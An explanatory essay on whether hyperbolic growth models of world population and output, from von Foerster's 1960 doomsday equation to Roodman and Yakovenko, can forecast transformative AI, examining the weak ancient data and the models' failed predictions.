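# Can quantitative long-run history forecast the arrival of advanced AI?

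## What is being forecast, and what would make a forecast reliable

Quantitative long-run history is the study of the human past through data that span centuries or millennia, such as population, economic output, and the size and complexity of societies. Economists and historians mostly use these data to explain past changes, above all the rise of farming and the industrial revolution. A few economists, physicists and engineers have also extrapolated the data into the future, and some of their forecasts have entered the debate about when advanced AI will arrive.

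The forecasts start from the fact that, over most of the past ten thousand years, the human economy tended to grow faster, in percentage terms, the larger it became. A short formula describes this pattern well and, when extrapolated, reaches infinity on a particular date. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) used world population and put that date at Friday, 13 November 2026. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) used both population and output and put it at 2052, give or take ten years. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) used output alone and put it at 2047, adding that if the long-run pattern continues, AI is the most plausible cause of the next economic explosion.

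Nobody expects the number of people or goods to become infinite. So anyone who wants to learn something about AI from the date when a growth formula reaches infinity must first infer some real change in the pace of growth, and then infer something about AI from that change. Either inference can fail without the other.

### Output, growth and transformative AI

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Roodman did this work, explains it as gross domestic product for the whole world. Roodman's series begins in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is four million people living on about $400 a year each. It ends in 2019 at about $74 trillion, roughly 46,000 times as much, after between fifteen and sixteen doublings. If the doublings had been evenly spaced, each would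 have taken nearly 800 years, but the latest took nineteen.

A quantity's doubling time is how long it takes to double at its current growth rate. Under exponential growth, the percentage growth rate is constant, so every doubling takes the same time, as when the number of people carrying a virus doubles every week. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the size of the quantity, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

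The other term to pin down is transformative AI, and here the definitions are looser. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky listed three things that would probably qualify:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition;
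- AI that could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or behind more than half of all wages;
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, powerful enough to be the main driver of the transition.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argued that it remains unclear what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean. One solution is to set a numerical threshold. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked about explosive growth, meaning growth of gross world product (GWP) above 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI itself by its effect on output, as AI that drives GWP to grow at about 20–30% a year. A forecast of transformative AI on Cotra's definition is therefore also a forecast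 of very fast growth, whereas a surveillance system might qualify on Karnofsky's definition even if GWP hardly changed.

### The growth equation

Most of the curves in this literature are versions of one equation:

g = s · y^B

Here y is the size of the economy or the population, g is its growth rate, and s is a constant that sets the general pace. The exponent B measures how strongly size affects growth. If B is 0, y^B equals 1 whatever the size, so the growth rate is always s and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. If B is 0.5, an economy has to be four times as large to grow twice as fast.

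For any B above 0, the equation has this solution:

y = [B · s · (t* − t)]^(−1/B)

Here, t is the current date and t* is a fixed future date. As t approaches t*, the bracket shrinks to zero, and because the exponent is negative, y goes to infinity. Mathematicians call t* a finite-time singularity. Each doubling of y takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. The time left until t* is 1/(B·g), where g is today's growth rate, so a forecaster who trusts the equation needs only B and g to calculate t*.

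If B = 1 and the economy's present doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, then 12.5, and so on. Each doubling uses up half of the time remaining before year 200, so the running total approaches 200 years but never reaches it. Infinitely many doublings therefore occur before year 200, and the formula gives no finite value for the size of the economy at that date.

The date depends heavily on the size of B. The table applies the equation to an economy now growing at 3% a year, close to the world economy's recent pace.

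| B | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Years until the formula is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | never |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | about 333 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | about 67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | about 33 |

Published estimates of B cover much of that range. Von Foerster and colleagues found a value of almost exactly 1 for population. For output, Roodman estimated 0.55, and *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, suggests a value between 0.5 and 0.75. AI Impacts also calculated that an economy currently growing at 1% a year would reach infinite output in about 200 years, which is what the equation gives for B = 0.5.

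The table helps clarify a dispute about words that has confused this literature. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examined a "Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis", stated mostly as the claim that the growth rate has been roughly proportional to the size of the economy, meaning B is about 1. Roodman replied in the discussion below the post that the important question is whether B is above 0, since any positive value produces a singularity. (This is why "hyperbolic" here covers every positive B, though some authors keep the word for B = 1.) Roodman is right mathematically, and Johansen and Sornette make the same observation about arbitrarily small positive powers. But a B of 0.1 puts the singularity more than three centuries away, so finding that a singularity lies ahead is a rather weak result. To forecast AI, one needs to know the size of B, and B needs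 to remain stable.

### Why the infinity marks the end of the model's range

In the example with B = 1, the eighth doubling takes about nine months and the eighteenth takes less than seven hours. Long before that, delays that the equation leaves out would have limited growth, because people need years to raise children, build power stations and learn new methods. In the equation, growth is continuous and every gain adds to further growth at once.

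Restoring the delays removes the infinity. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives hyperbolic curves from a model of how new combinations arise out of existing ones. The singularity comes from treating time as continuous, and the step-by-step version of the same model never diverges. The example above also stays finite if the economy updates its growth rate only once a year. After reaching 200 times its original size, the economy doubles in one year, triples in the next, and grows sevenfold and then forty-three-fold in the two after that. Such growth is still worrying, and Roodman likewise concludes that removing the infinity leaves output that gets "stupendously big".

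More importantly, the equation leaves out natural resources and the way people change their behaviour as circumstances change. When Roodman took a fuller model with several inputs and added a stock of resources that economic activity could use up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. Johansen and Sornette regard singularities as "mathematical idealisations" that signal a change of regime. They think the change may already have begun, because world population growth peaked around 1970, some eighty years before their date for the singularity. Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run social change, sees the singularity as an inflection point after which the pace of global evolution slows.

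So people have interpreted the same feature of the same family of curves as a sign of a boom, a collapse and a long slowdown. The equation cannot show which is right, because all three would happen in conditions where it no longer holds. Economic models of AI have a similar limit. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gives about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, but warns against confidence, partly because the prediction applies models outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

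### Four tests for a forecast

The best reason to consult such curves anyway is that they offer an outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar cases rather than the details of the present one. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes how decision makers treat each problem as unique and neglect "the statistics of the past". *Inside Outside View*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives an everyday example. Someone who can do a fifth of a project each day expects to finish in five days. But they have finished every earlier project just before the deadline, and this deadline is thirty days away, so thirty days is the better guess.

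Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applies this to the world economy. An inside view, based on slowing population growth and steady income growth in rich countries, gives future growth of 2.5% a year or less. The outside view, based on the twelve-thousand-year record, suggests that growth rates can change a great deal. The analogy is imperfect because the person with the deadline has many finished projects to count, while the world economy has had one history, with perhaps two great accelerations. Roodman also grants, in the discussion of Garfinkel's post, that rival models have an equal claim to be outside views, even one based on how bacteria multiply. An outside view therefore still has to pass some tests before it counts as a good forecast.

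A reliable forecasting model should predict data it was not fitted to, because a close fit to the past is surprisingly easy to achieve. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (Korotayev and Malkov, 2012) accounts for more than 99% of the variation in world population and output from 1 to 1973 CE with a very simple model. The model describes those years well, but its fit is no evidence about the years after 1973. In his comments on Garfinkel, Roodman explains that if a modeller adds an error term without specifying how the errors should behave, a curve of any shape will fit, including the Manhattan skyline. The errors should look random. A curve that is too low in every year after 1950 has the wrong shape, even if the errors are small.

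A hindcast is a more demanding check. The modeller fits the curve only to data up to some past date, then compares its predictions with what followed. When Roodman did this with data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 came out around the 95th percentile of the simulated paths, so the industrial revolution was unlikely under the model, but not extremely so. Even a good hindcast is weaker evidence than a good forecast, because whoever chose a hyperbolic formula in 1960 or 2020 already knew that growth had sped up after 1700.

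A forecast is more useful if its range of dates is narrow enough to plan around. A government or a foundation can plan around "between 2040 and 2060" but not around "within a few centuries". These forecasts give narrow ranges, with five and a half years either side of the predicted date for Von Foerster and colleagues, ten for Johansen and Sornette, and sixteen for Roodman. But Von Foerster and colleagues' range ends in 2032 and Johansen and Sornette's begins in 2042, so the two don't overlap, even though both teams used much the same population history and closely related formulas. The likely reason, which Roodman states explicitly, is that the range allows for the randomness of history and for imprecision in fitting the model, but rests on the doubtful assumption that the model has the right structure.

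**Does the answer survive reasonable changes of data and method?** Researchers have to decide where the series begins, which estimates of ancient population to use, how heavily to weight recent decades and which curve to fit. None of these choices has a single correct answer, so a sound forecast shouldn't depend much on any of them. Johansen and Sornette found that curves reaching infinity in 2030, 2040 and 2050 all captured the acceleration of world population. When they fitted the date too, they got 2078. They then added oscillations to the curve to estimate the date more precisely. AI Impacts found that the date also depends on the period used. Growth between about 0 and 500 CE implied a date somewhere between 1700 and 2000, and growth between 1300 and 1950 implied one in the late twentieth century. Both dates have passed. Growth between 500 and 1000 CE implied a date around 2100.

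The growth equation contains no term for computers, algorithms or research, so it would produce the same t* in a world where nobody had thought of AI. To forecast AI from it, a forecaster needs a separate argument that AI would cause the predicted growth and that no other technology would do so first. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* works out what the model implies for AI timelines, but first tells readers not to use it to predict transformative AI, because models with more relevant information exist. It still uses the curve to answer people who say that transformative AI would be out of line with all of history. That answer doesn't require a date, so a model could support it even if all its precise predictions failed.

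*Phase Transitions and AGI* uses the long record differently. It considers extrapolation a fairly weak reason to expect transformative growth within a century, but argues that the data support a mechanism in which population and technology drive each other's growth. On this account, growth stopped accelerating when richer societies began having fewer children, and AI that could do the work of people might restart the acceleration. If that is right, forecasters mainly need evidence about how well AI can replace human labour, and t* adds little to that evidence.

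## Where the numbers for the distant past come from

To estimate B, the exponent in the growth equation, a researcher needs growth rates from when the population was small. Calculating a growth rate requires population figures for the start and end of a period, and hardly any country took a modern census before the nineteenth century. Yet the series that forecasters use go back to 10,000 BCE, and some go back a million years.

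### How to estimate a population that nobody counted

The most widely used figures come from a reference book for general readers, *Atlas of World Population History* (McEvedy and Jones, 1978). It puts the world's population in 10,000 BCE at four million and explains how it arrives at that estimate.

In their atlas, McEvedy and Jones start with *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, whose range they put at 68 million square kilometres. They assume that a quarter of this land was habitable. Gorillas live at about one per square kilometre, but they eat only plants. Animals that eat meat have to live further apart because most of the energy is lost at each step up the food chain. McEvedy and Jones therefore assume one person per ten square kilometres, which gives 1.7 million people. Modern humans later roughly doubled their territory by spreading into the far north, Australia and the Americas,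 and the climate improved, which brings the total to about four million. The assumed density roughly matches that of Aboriginal Australians, but the calculation doesn't use any count of ancient people.

The usual estimate of the world's population in 5000 BCE is five million. McEvedy and Jones thought farmers were still cultivating too little land to have raised the total much.

The evidence for 1 CE is better, because two large states had counted people. A Chinese census of 2 CE recorded nearly 60 million. Roman censuses recorded citizens, though historians still disagree about whether the totals include women and children. For the rest of the world, McEvedy and Jones estimated each region's population from how many people a given kind of farming could feed or from what had happened in neighbouring countries. Their regional figures add up to a world total of 170 million.

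Other scholars have reached much higher totals. A U.S. Census Bureau comparison lists estimates of world population in 1 CE from 170 to 400 million. The ranges for later dates are proportionally narrower, at 425–540 million for 1500 and 1,550–1,762 million for 1900. McEvedy and Jones wrote that common sense usually leaves an answer "fairly certain within an order of magnitude", and they acknowledged that they had occasionally guessed.

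### One set of guesses, many series

For dates before 10,000 BCE, most authors rely on a 1960 *Scientific American* article by the ecologist Edward Deevey. Deevey multiplied the area that humans occupied by an assumed density. For 300,000 BCE, 85 million square kilometres at 0.012 people per square kilometre gives about a million people. He put the population at 125,000 in 1 million BCE and at 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE.

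Kremer (1993), whose paper on population and technology brought hyperbolic growth into mainstream economics, combined Deevey's figures with those of McEvedy and Jones and added United Nations data for recent decades. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) uses Kremer's population figures, as did Brad De Long when he estimated world output back to 1 million BCE. Angus Maddison, whose output estimates are the standard ones for the past two thousand years, drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500. HYDE, a database built for climate modelling, cites Maddison as well as McEvedy and Jones. Roodman found no sign that HYDE adds new information about ancient populations, and concluded that its main contribution is interpolating between existing estimates.

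The resemblance between these series is weak evidence that they are accurate. Roodman notes that published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but also that authors have copied and adjusted one another's figures. The wide range for 1 CE is probably a better guide to how uncertain the figures are.

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* reports that Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to derive from "a single speculative paragraph" in an older book. This is probably the paragraph in which McEvedy and Jones describe the population growing by nearly half between 5000 and 4000 BCE, doubling in each of the next three millennia, and then doubling again in only 500 years. Kremer's figures follow that description closely: 5 million in 5000 BCE, then 7, 14, 27 and 50 million at thousand-year intervals, and 100 million in 500 BCE. Any curve fitted to these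 six figures therefore rests on a few sentences of informed guesswork.

### Output before 1500 is mostly population

*How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, found only two attempts to estimate long-run world output that came close to best practice, De Long's and Maddison's. Both multiply the population figures above by an estimate of income per person, so they don't give forecasters a second, independent record.

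Roodman assumes an average income of $400 a year in 10,000 BCE, which is Maddison's figure for subsistence. For later dates he uses Maddison's estimates of average world income, which are $467 in 1 CE, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500. So income per person rose by about 40% in 11,500 years, while population rose more than a hundredfold. GWP before 1500 is therefore nearly proportional to population, and a formula that fits both has passed roughly one independent test.

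The small part of the numbers that doesn't come from population is also partly assumed. Between the dates of Maddison's estimates, Roodman assumes that income rose and fell with population. As he points out, this makes average world income fall from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, the century of the Black Death, although historians think the survivors in Europe became richer.

De Long instead inferred early incomes from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. De Long applied this relationship to Kremer's population growth rates to estimate incomes back to 1 million BCE. Roodman doubts that a pattern from the period when people were escaping subsistence can describe the long era when nearly everyone lived close to it. De Long's estimates also show income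 rising substantially between 1 and 1000 CE, while those Maddison later published show it falling slightly.

### What an error of half does to the growth rate

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, commenting below Garfinkel's post, noted that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population figure for 1 CE would be enough to remove the apparent speed-up after that year, and that the real error could easily be larger. The table keeps McEvedy and Jones's figures for 10,000 BCE (4 million) and 1500 CE (425 million) and changes only the figure for 1 CE. The middle row uses their estimate for that year, and the other two rows use that estimate divided by 1.5 and multiplied by 1.5.

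| Population in 1 CE | Yearly growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Yearly growth, 1 to 1500 CE | Later rate relative to earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.033% | 0.088% | 2.6 times |
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.061% | 1.6 times |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% | 0.8 times |

Growth sped up by about 60% if we use the atlas's figure, but slowed down if we use 255 million, even though the population was by then more than sixty times as large as in 10,000 BCE. The 255 million estimate comes from the French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben, and the U.S. Census Bureau lists it beside the others. Growth still slows slightly if we also replace the 425 million for 1500 with Biraben's figure of 460 million.

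The evidence for the later acceleration is much stronger. McEvedy and Jones estimate that population grew by 45% during the eighteenth century, or about 0.37% a year, more than four times the highest rate in the table. Kremer admitted that his data contain measurement error, but thought there could be "little doubt" that growth has sped up over human history as a whole, and he was surely right. It is uncertain whether growth was already speeding up before about 1500, as a stable growth equation requires, or whether most of the change came in a few jumps.

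Garfinkel estimated the exponent from population data that stop in 1700 and got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range rules out a growth rate proportional to population size, but it is consistent with both exponential growth and a moderate size effect. Garfinkel puts little weight on the result because the data are poor. Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, likewise found that the evidence for hyperbolic growth depends heavily on including modern data.

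Errors of this size barely affect the date when Roodman's formula reaches infinity. HYDE's error margins are 100% either way for 10,000 BCE, 75% for 1 CE, 25% for 1700 and 1% for 2000. When Roodman used these margins to scale all the past figures down together, his median date moved from 2047 to 2050, and when he scaled them up together, it moved to 2043. This is probably because modern growth is so much faster than ancient growth that the difference largely determines B, whatever happened in between. The date can therefore look robust even if the data don't establish that growth was speeding up for most of the period the curve covers.

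### Series with more evidence behind them

Garfinkel also looked at archaeological data that he believed economists had not yet analysed. Living things absorb radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so archaeologists can date charcoal, seeds and bones. If more people leave more remains, the number of samples from each century gives a rough index of a region's population.

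Many of the resulting curves show a burst of growth somewhere between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, which archaeologists often attribute to the start of intensive farming in that region. This affects the comparison in the table, because if population was already doubling every 2,000 years or so before 1 CE, the growth of the next 1,500 years may not have been an acceleration. Garfinkel judged that the best-grounded data, taken together, are "at least weakly in tension" with growth in proportion to size.

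Christiano doubted that radiocarbon can track changes in growth when people are also changing how they live and what they make. A village that builds more hearths leaves more charcoal even if its population has not grown. He also objected to fitting two exponential curves with a break between them, because the break falls at a different time in each region. When he fitted curves to simulated growth that accelerated smoothly but with random shocks, individual runs looked much like the archaeological graphs.

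Radiocarbon dates also pose a statistical problem. Each date is a range of possible years, and the most common method adds the ranges together, so the total can rise and fall for reasons unrelated to population. Newer methods directly estimate when the rate of finds changed, but they can't distinguish a change in population from a change in people's habits. In his reply to Christiano, Garfinkel gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are close to useless for choosing between smooth and sudden growth. He also didn't know whether archaeologists had identified "intensive agriculture" independently or had applied the label wherever growth took off.

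Genetic data are probably worse. Geneticists can estimate a population's "effective" size, which reflects its genetic diversity, but effective size can fall while the number of people rises, for instance when one group wipes out and replaces another.

China has the most promising population data before modern times, because its governments counted households and taxpayers for some two thousand years. Christiano thought that only the Chinese population series could count as evidence on its own, but he still expected a smoothly accelerating curve to fit it once one averaged over short-term swings and allowed for a reasonable amount of noise. McEvedy and Jones estimated that the Mongol invasions of the thirteenth century killed about 35 million Chinese. Such large losses make a gradual change in the trend hard to detect.

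Europe has better records, but they start later. For England, the historians Wrigley and Schofield worked backwards from the 1841 census, using records of births and deaths and rougher estimates of migration, to estimate the population in every year back to 1541. For France, Roodman uses an income series that is well supported from 1280 onwards by wages and prices in documents such as the building accounts of Chartres Cathedral. Economic historians have also built series for English output and productivity starting at about the same time. Researchers can use these records to test theories of steady acceleration by checking whether a leading economy was speeding up before it had factories and steam engines. They can't use them to measure how fast the world grew before 1000 CE, and England had only about one per cent of the world's people.

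### Ideas about growth that became data

The economic historian Timothy Guinnane, the most thorough critic of the atlas, argued in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021) that its figures for most countries before 1500 are little more than guesses. For Burma, the sources are a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet the atlas gives populations back to 400 BCE. It gives Afghanistan exactly half of Iran's population at every date before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda identical populations until 1800. For 35% of countries, it shows the same population growth between the years 1 and 1000.

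Rounding adds to the uncertainty. The atlas shows Portugal's population growing from 0.9 million in 1400 to 1.25 million in 1500, a gain of 39%, but under its rounding rules the unrounded estimates could give a gain of anywhere from about 20% to about 60%.

Guinnane was writing mainly about economists who use these figures to compare countries, and some of his objections matter less for a world total. Rounding hardly affects a sum of 170 million, and independent errors would partly cancel out. But errors don't cancel out when one country's estimate is based on another's. If the guess for Iran is too high, the guess for Afghanistan is too high as well, and adding them makes the error bigger.

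His more serious objection is that McEvedy and Jones often estimated a population from their view of the local economy. An economist who uses those estimates to measure economic growth is then recovering what they assumed. Maddison's figures have the same problem, because he changed only 23% of the atlas's country figures for the year 1000. Guinnane reports that Maddison preferred the atlas's African figures to earlier ones because they "assumed a more dynamic growth process", without independent evidence that Africa's economy had grown that way.

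The same thing happened with Deevey's estimates, at the start of the chain. Birchenall points out that Deevey assumed humans had both occupied more land and lived more densely on it over the past million years. Because both rise together, his estimates show accelerating population growth by construction. Deevey later wrote that his treatment "was not very professional".

The clearest case is the figure for 1 CE. McEvedy and Jones chose 170 million, knowing that most other scholars favoured about 300 million. Their main reason was their study of the Roman provinces, which they thought ruled out the higher totals. But they also argued that a low figure "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone agrees describes human population growth, and suggested that Deevey had got his figure of 133 million from his graph in much the same way. They didn't smooth everything, since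 their totals stop growing between 200 and 400 CE. But growth speeds up after 1 CE in the table above because of the 170 million figure, which they chose partly because it suited a curve.

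## Population curves and the date that passed in November 2026

Von Foerster and two colleagues in the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department published their population curve in 1960, eighteen years before McEvedy and Jones's atlas. They gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, from sources such as the *Encyclopedia Americana* and the *World Almanac*. They discarded any estimate that seemed to copy another and left 1958 out of the calculation.

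### Why more people might mean faster growth

Most animal populations grow more slowly as they get crowded, because their members compete for food and are easier targets for predators. Biologists often describe this with the logistic equation, in which the growth rate falls steadily as numbers rise, until the population levels off at a ceiling. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes come close to this pattern.

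Von Foerster and colleagues thought people might be an exception because they communicate. Creatures that communicate can form coalitions, until the whole population resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger population may then form a "more versatile and effective coalition" that copes better with hazards and improves everyone's living conditions. If so, the growth rate should rise with population.

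They therefore used the growth equation, with population as y. They expected the effect of size to be weak, but the best fit put B at about 1.01. The fitted formula is

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. It typically missed the historical estimates by about 7%.

The date 2026.87 falls in the middle of November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026) that the exact day was a joke and that the science didn't support it.

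The close fit is weak evidence for the coalition argument, because different arguments lead to the same kind of equation. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) gives several examples. In one, people raise the number of people the Earth can support. In another, knowledge and population each speed up the other's growth. Another describes financial bubbles, in which rising prices attract money that raises prices further.

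Von Foerster and colleagues also offered something like a hindcast. They wrote that Charlemagne, using their equation and the evidence available in his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They printed no calculations. The 2026 doomsday date came from the same equation, so the exercise compares extrapolations with each other, not with later population counts.

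Yakovenko's results cast doubt even on that comparison. The curve he fitted to modern estimates for 10,000 BCE to 1700 CE reaches infinity in 3130. Extended to today, it gives about 0.8 billion people, a tenth of the actual number. His formula differs from the 1960 one because it allows nearly exponential growth while the population is small, and the ancient population estimates are poor. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the apparent two-thousand-year pattern comes from the last three centuries.

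### The formula's record after 1960

The table compares the formula's values for the start of each year with United Nations figures. These include 5.3 billion for 1990, from *How Many People Can Earth Hold?* (Cohen, 1992), and 8.3 billion, reported in October 2026 in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error |
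|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 12% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 11% too high |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 56% too high |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 25 times too high |

For three decades the formula predicted too few people. The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner repeated the calculation with the 1972 population of 3.73 billion and again got 2026. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two later checks from *Science*: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The world reached four billion people in 1974, about six years before the formula's date for that total, and five billion in 1987, two or three years early.

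Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula became less accurate from around 1993. The two accounts are consistent, because the formula's total overtook the actual population in the mid-1990s. When Willms added data up to 2010, the data no longer supported the model.

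The forecast is wrong even allowing for its margin of five and a half years. If we move the date to the end of the margin, in 2032, and keep the other constants the same, the formula still gives about 29 billion people for the start of 2026.

### How it could do well for thirty years and then fail

A population total reflects all past growth, so it responds slowly when the growth rate changes. A formula can have the wrong growth rate for decades before its totals look obviously wrong. The next table compares the world's average growth rate between population milestones with the rate the formula implies for the same years.

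| Period | Actual growth per year | Formula's growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1974 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1974–1987 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 1987–1999 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 1999–2022 | 1.3% | 7.8% |

Between 1960 and 1974, the world's population grew faster than the formula implied and moved ahead of the predicted total. From the mid-1970s it grew more slowly than the formula implied, but it stayed ahead of the predicted total for another twenty years. When Umpleby found the population ahead of schedule in 1987, it had already been growing too slowly for the theory for more than a decade. Checking the growth rate could have exposed the problem much earlier than checking the total.

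The thirty good years were also a poor test of hyperbolic growth, because a hyperbola looks much like an exponential curve when its singularity is far away. Someone in 1960 who started from three billion people and assumed constant growth of 2% a year would have predicted 5.4 billion for 1990, which is closer to the truth than the formula's 5.0 billion. Their prediction for 2026 would have been off by only about a third.

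The two kinds of curve diverge when the doublings should get shorter. Hart (2026) points out in *News just in* that the world took 48 years to go from two to four billion people and another 48 to go from four to eight billion. The formula gives about 47 years for the first doubling and 23 for the second. In the fourteen years after 1960, the population averaged about three and a half billion and grew at 2.1% a year. Between 1999 and 2022, it averaged about twice that and grew at 1.3%. In the growth equation, these figures correspond to an exponent B of about −0.7, whereas von Foerster and colleagues had estimated it as 1.01, with a margin of about one per cent.

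Births per person fell for reasons that involve income, education and choice. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports that people worldwide are now probably having too few children to replace themselves. The growth equation has no separate term for births, so it could not have signalled the change.

### Whether the authors meant it

In 2026 Birchenall revisited the 1960 *Science* paper in "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Birchenall credits the paper with a modelling innovation and describes its early success and final failure. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, objects that this treats a tongue-in-cheek argument as a forecast. Von Foerster worked in cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. Rocha says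 he wanted to show that one can't predict such a system by extrapolating its past, and that humanity should limit its numbers before the planet did.

The 1960 paper mostly supports Rocha. Its subtitle makes the prediction conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years. Its last section proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population constant as a thermostat holds a temperature. By the paper's calculation, this would require cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family.

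Something close to that has happened. Hart reports that since 1960 annual births have fallen from 32 to 16 per thousand people, and the average number of children per woman from five to 2.2. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation, but the paper's last section is about how to bring about such a change.

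But the paper also makes claims that are hard to read as satire of forecasting. It claims to predict doomsday to within about ten years, because the prediction extrapolates only 4% beyond the last observation. It also expresses "considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations. The 4% refers to time, but the extrapolation in population was unlimited, because under the formula the population doubles infinitely many times in those last 66 years.

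Rocha's reading also makes the formula less useful for forecasting. If the formula shows only what would happen without a change, then 2026 is the latest date by which growth had to slow. Growth peaked around 1970, more than half a century earlier. Such a date can be a useful warning, but forecasters can't use it to predict when the change will come.

### Johansen and Sornette's change of regime

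When Johansen and Sornette returned to the question in 2001, growth had been slowing for thirty years, which they took as a sign that their change of regime had begun. They compared the process to a coin spinning on a table, which wobbles faster and faster as it settles. In an idealised model the wobble becomes infinitely fast, but friction stops a real coin's acceleration shortly before that point. They thought no new technology of the familiar kind could prevent the change, because innovation drove growth toward the singularity.

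The oscillations behind their date of 2052 get shorter as the singularity approaches, each lasting a little over a third as long as the one before. Including the oscillations cut the typical error by about three quarters, but the formula has seven adjustable constants and the population series had few points. The best fit reached infinity in 2056, and another acceptable fit in 2079.

To test how stable the date was, they repeated the fit on eight versions of the data, with a few points missing from the beginning or end or, in one case, an extra point for 1999. Seven versions gave similar results, and the margin of ten years either way appears to describe the spread of those seven. These versions share most of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. The version that disagreed stopped in 1970, which makes it the closest of the eight to a real hindcast.

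Johansen and Sornette found further support in the Dow Jones share index, where a similar formula gave a date of 2053. But they had rejected most of the possible fits, keeping five whose constants were compatible with their earlier findings on stock-market crashes.

Their reading is also hard to test, because faster growth would have shown the world approaching the singularity, and they counted slower growth as a sign that it was already close. If the predicted change is the end of accelerating population growth, it had happened before they wrote, and population data don't show what else might happen around 2052.

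### Yakovenko's population peak

Yakovenko's 2025 paper makes a much more testable prediction. He plots 1/N against time, where N is the population. Under hyperbolic growth with B = 1, the points fall along a straight line, and the population becomes infinite when the line reaches zero. The data from about 1800 to 2000 lie close to such a line, which reaches zero in 2030. Before 1700 the line is about a quarter as steep. Yakovenko attributes the change to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels.

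After 2000 the points rise above the line. Yakovenko therefore replaces it with a curve that follows the line until near the end, bends before reaching zero and then turns back up. A simplified version of his formula is

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

where C is 263 billion. Far from 2030, the 32 hardly matters and the formula gives the old hyperbola. In 2030 the first term under the root is zero, so the population peaks at C/32, or about 8.2 billion. After that, it falls as fast as it rose. Because 2062 is as far from 2030 as 1998 is, the formula gives both years the same population, 5.8 billion. That would be a loss of 2.4 billion people in 32 years.

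The data cannot directly support that decline, because all the observations so far come from before the peak. The fall mirrors the rise because Yakovenko chose a symmetrical formula, borrowed from a method in quantum physics, and he acknowledges that other choices are possible. The physicist Sergei Kapitza started from the same hyperbola but assumed that the yearly increase in population would peak at the singularity date. In his version, the population levels off at a high total and never declines. Yakovenko rejects this version because the yearly increase had already peaked by about 2000, too early for a singularity in 2030.

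The date partly depends on the same choice. Yakovenko found that singularity dates of 2040 and 2050 fit the data up to 2000 reasonably well. He ruled them out because, with those dates, his particular way of rounding off the peak could not match the data after 2000.

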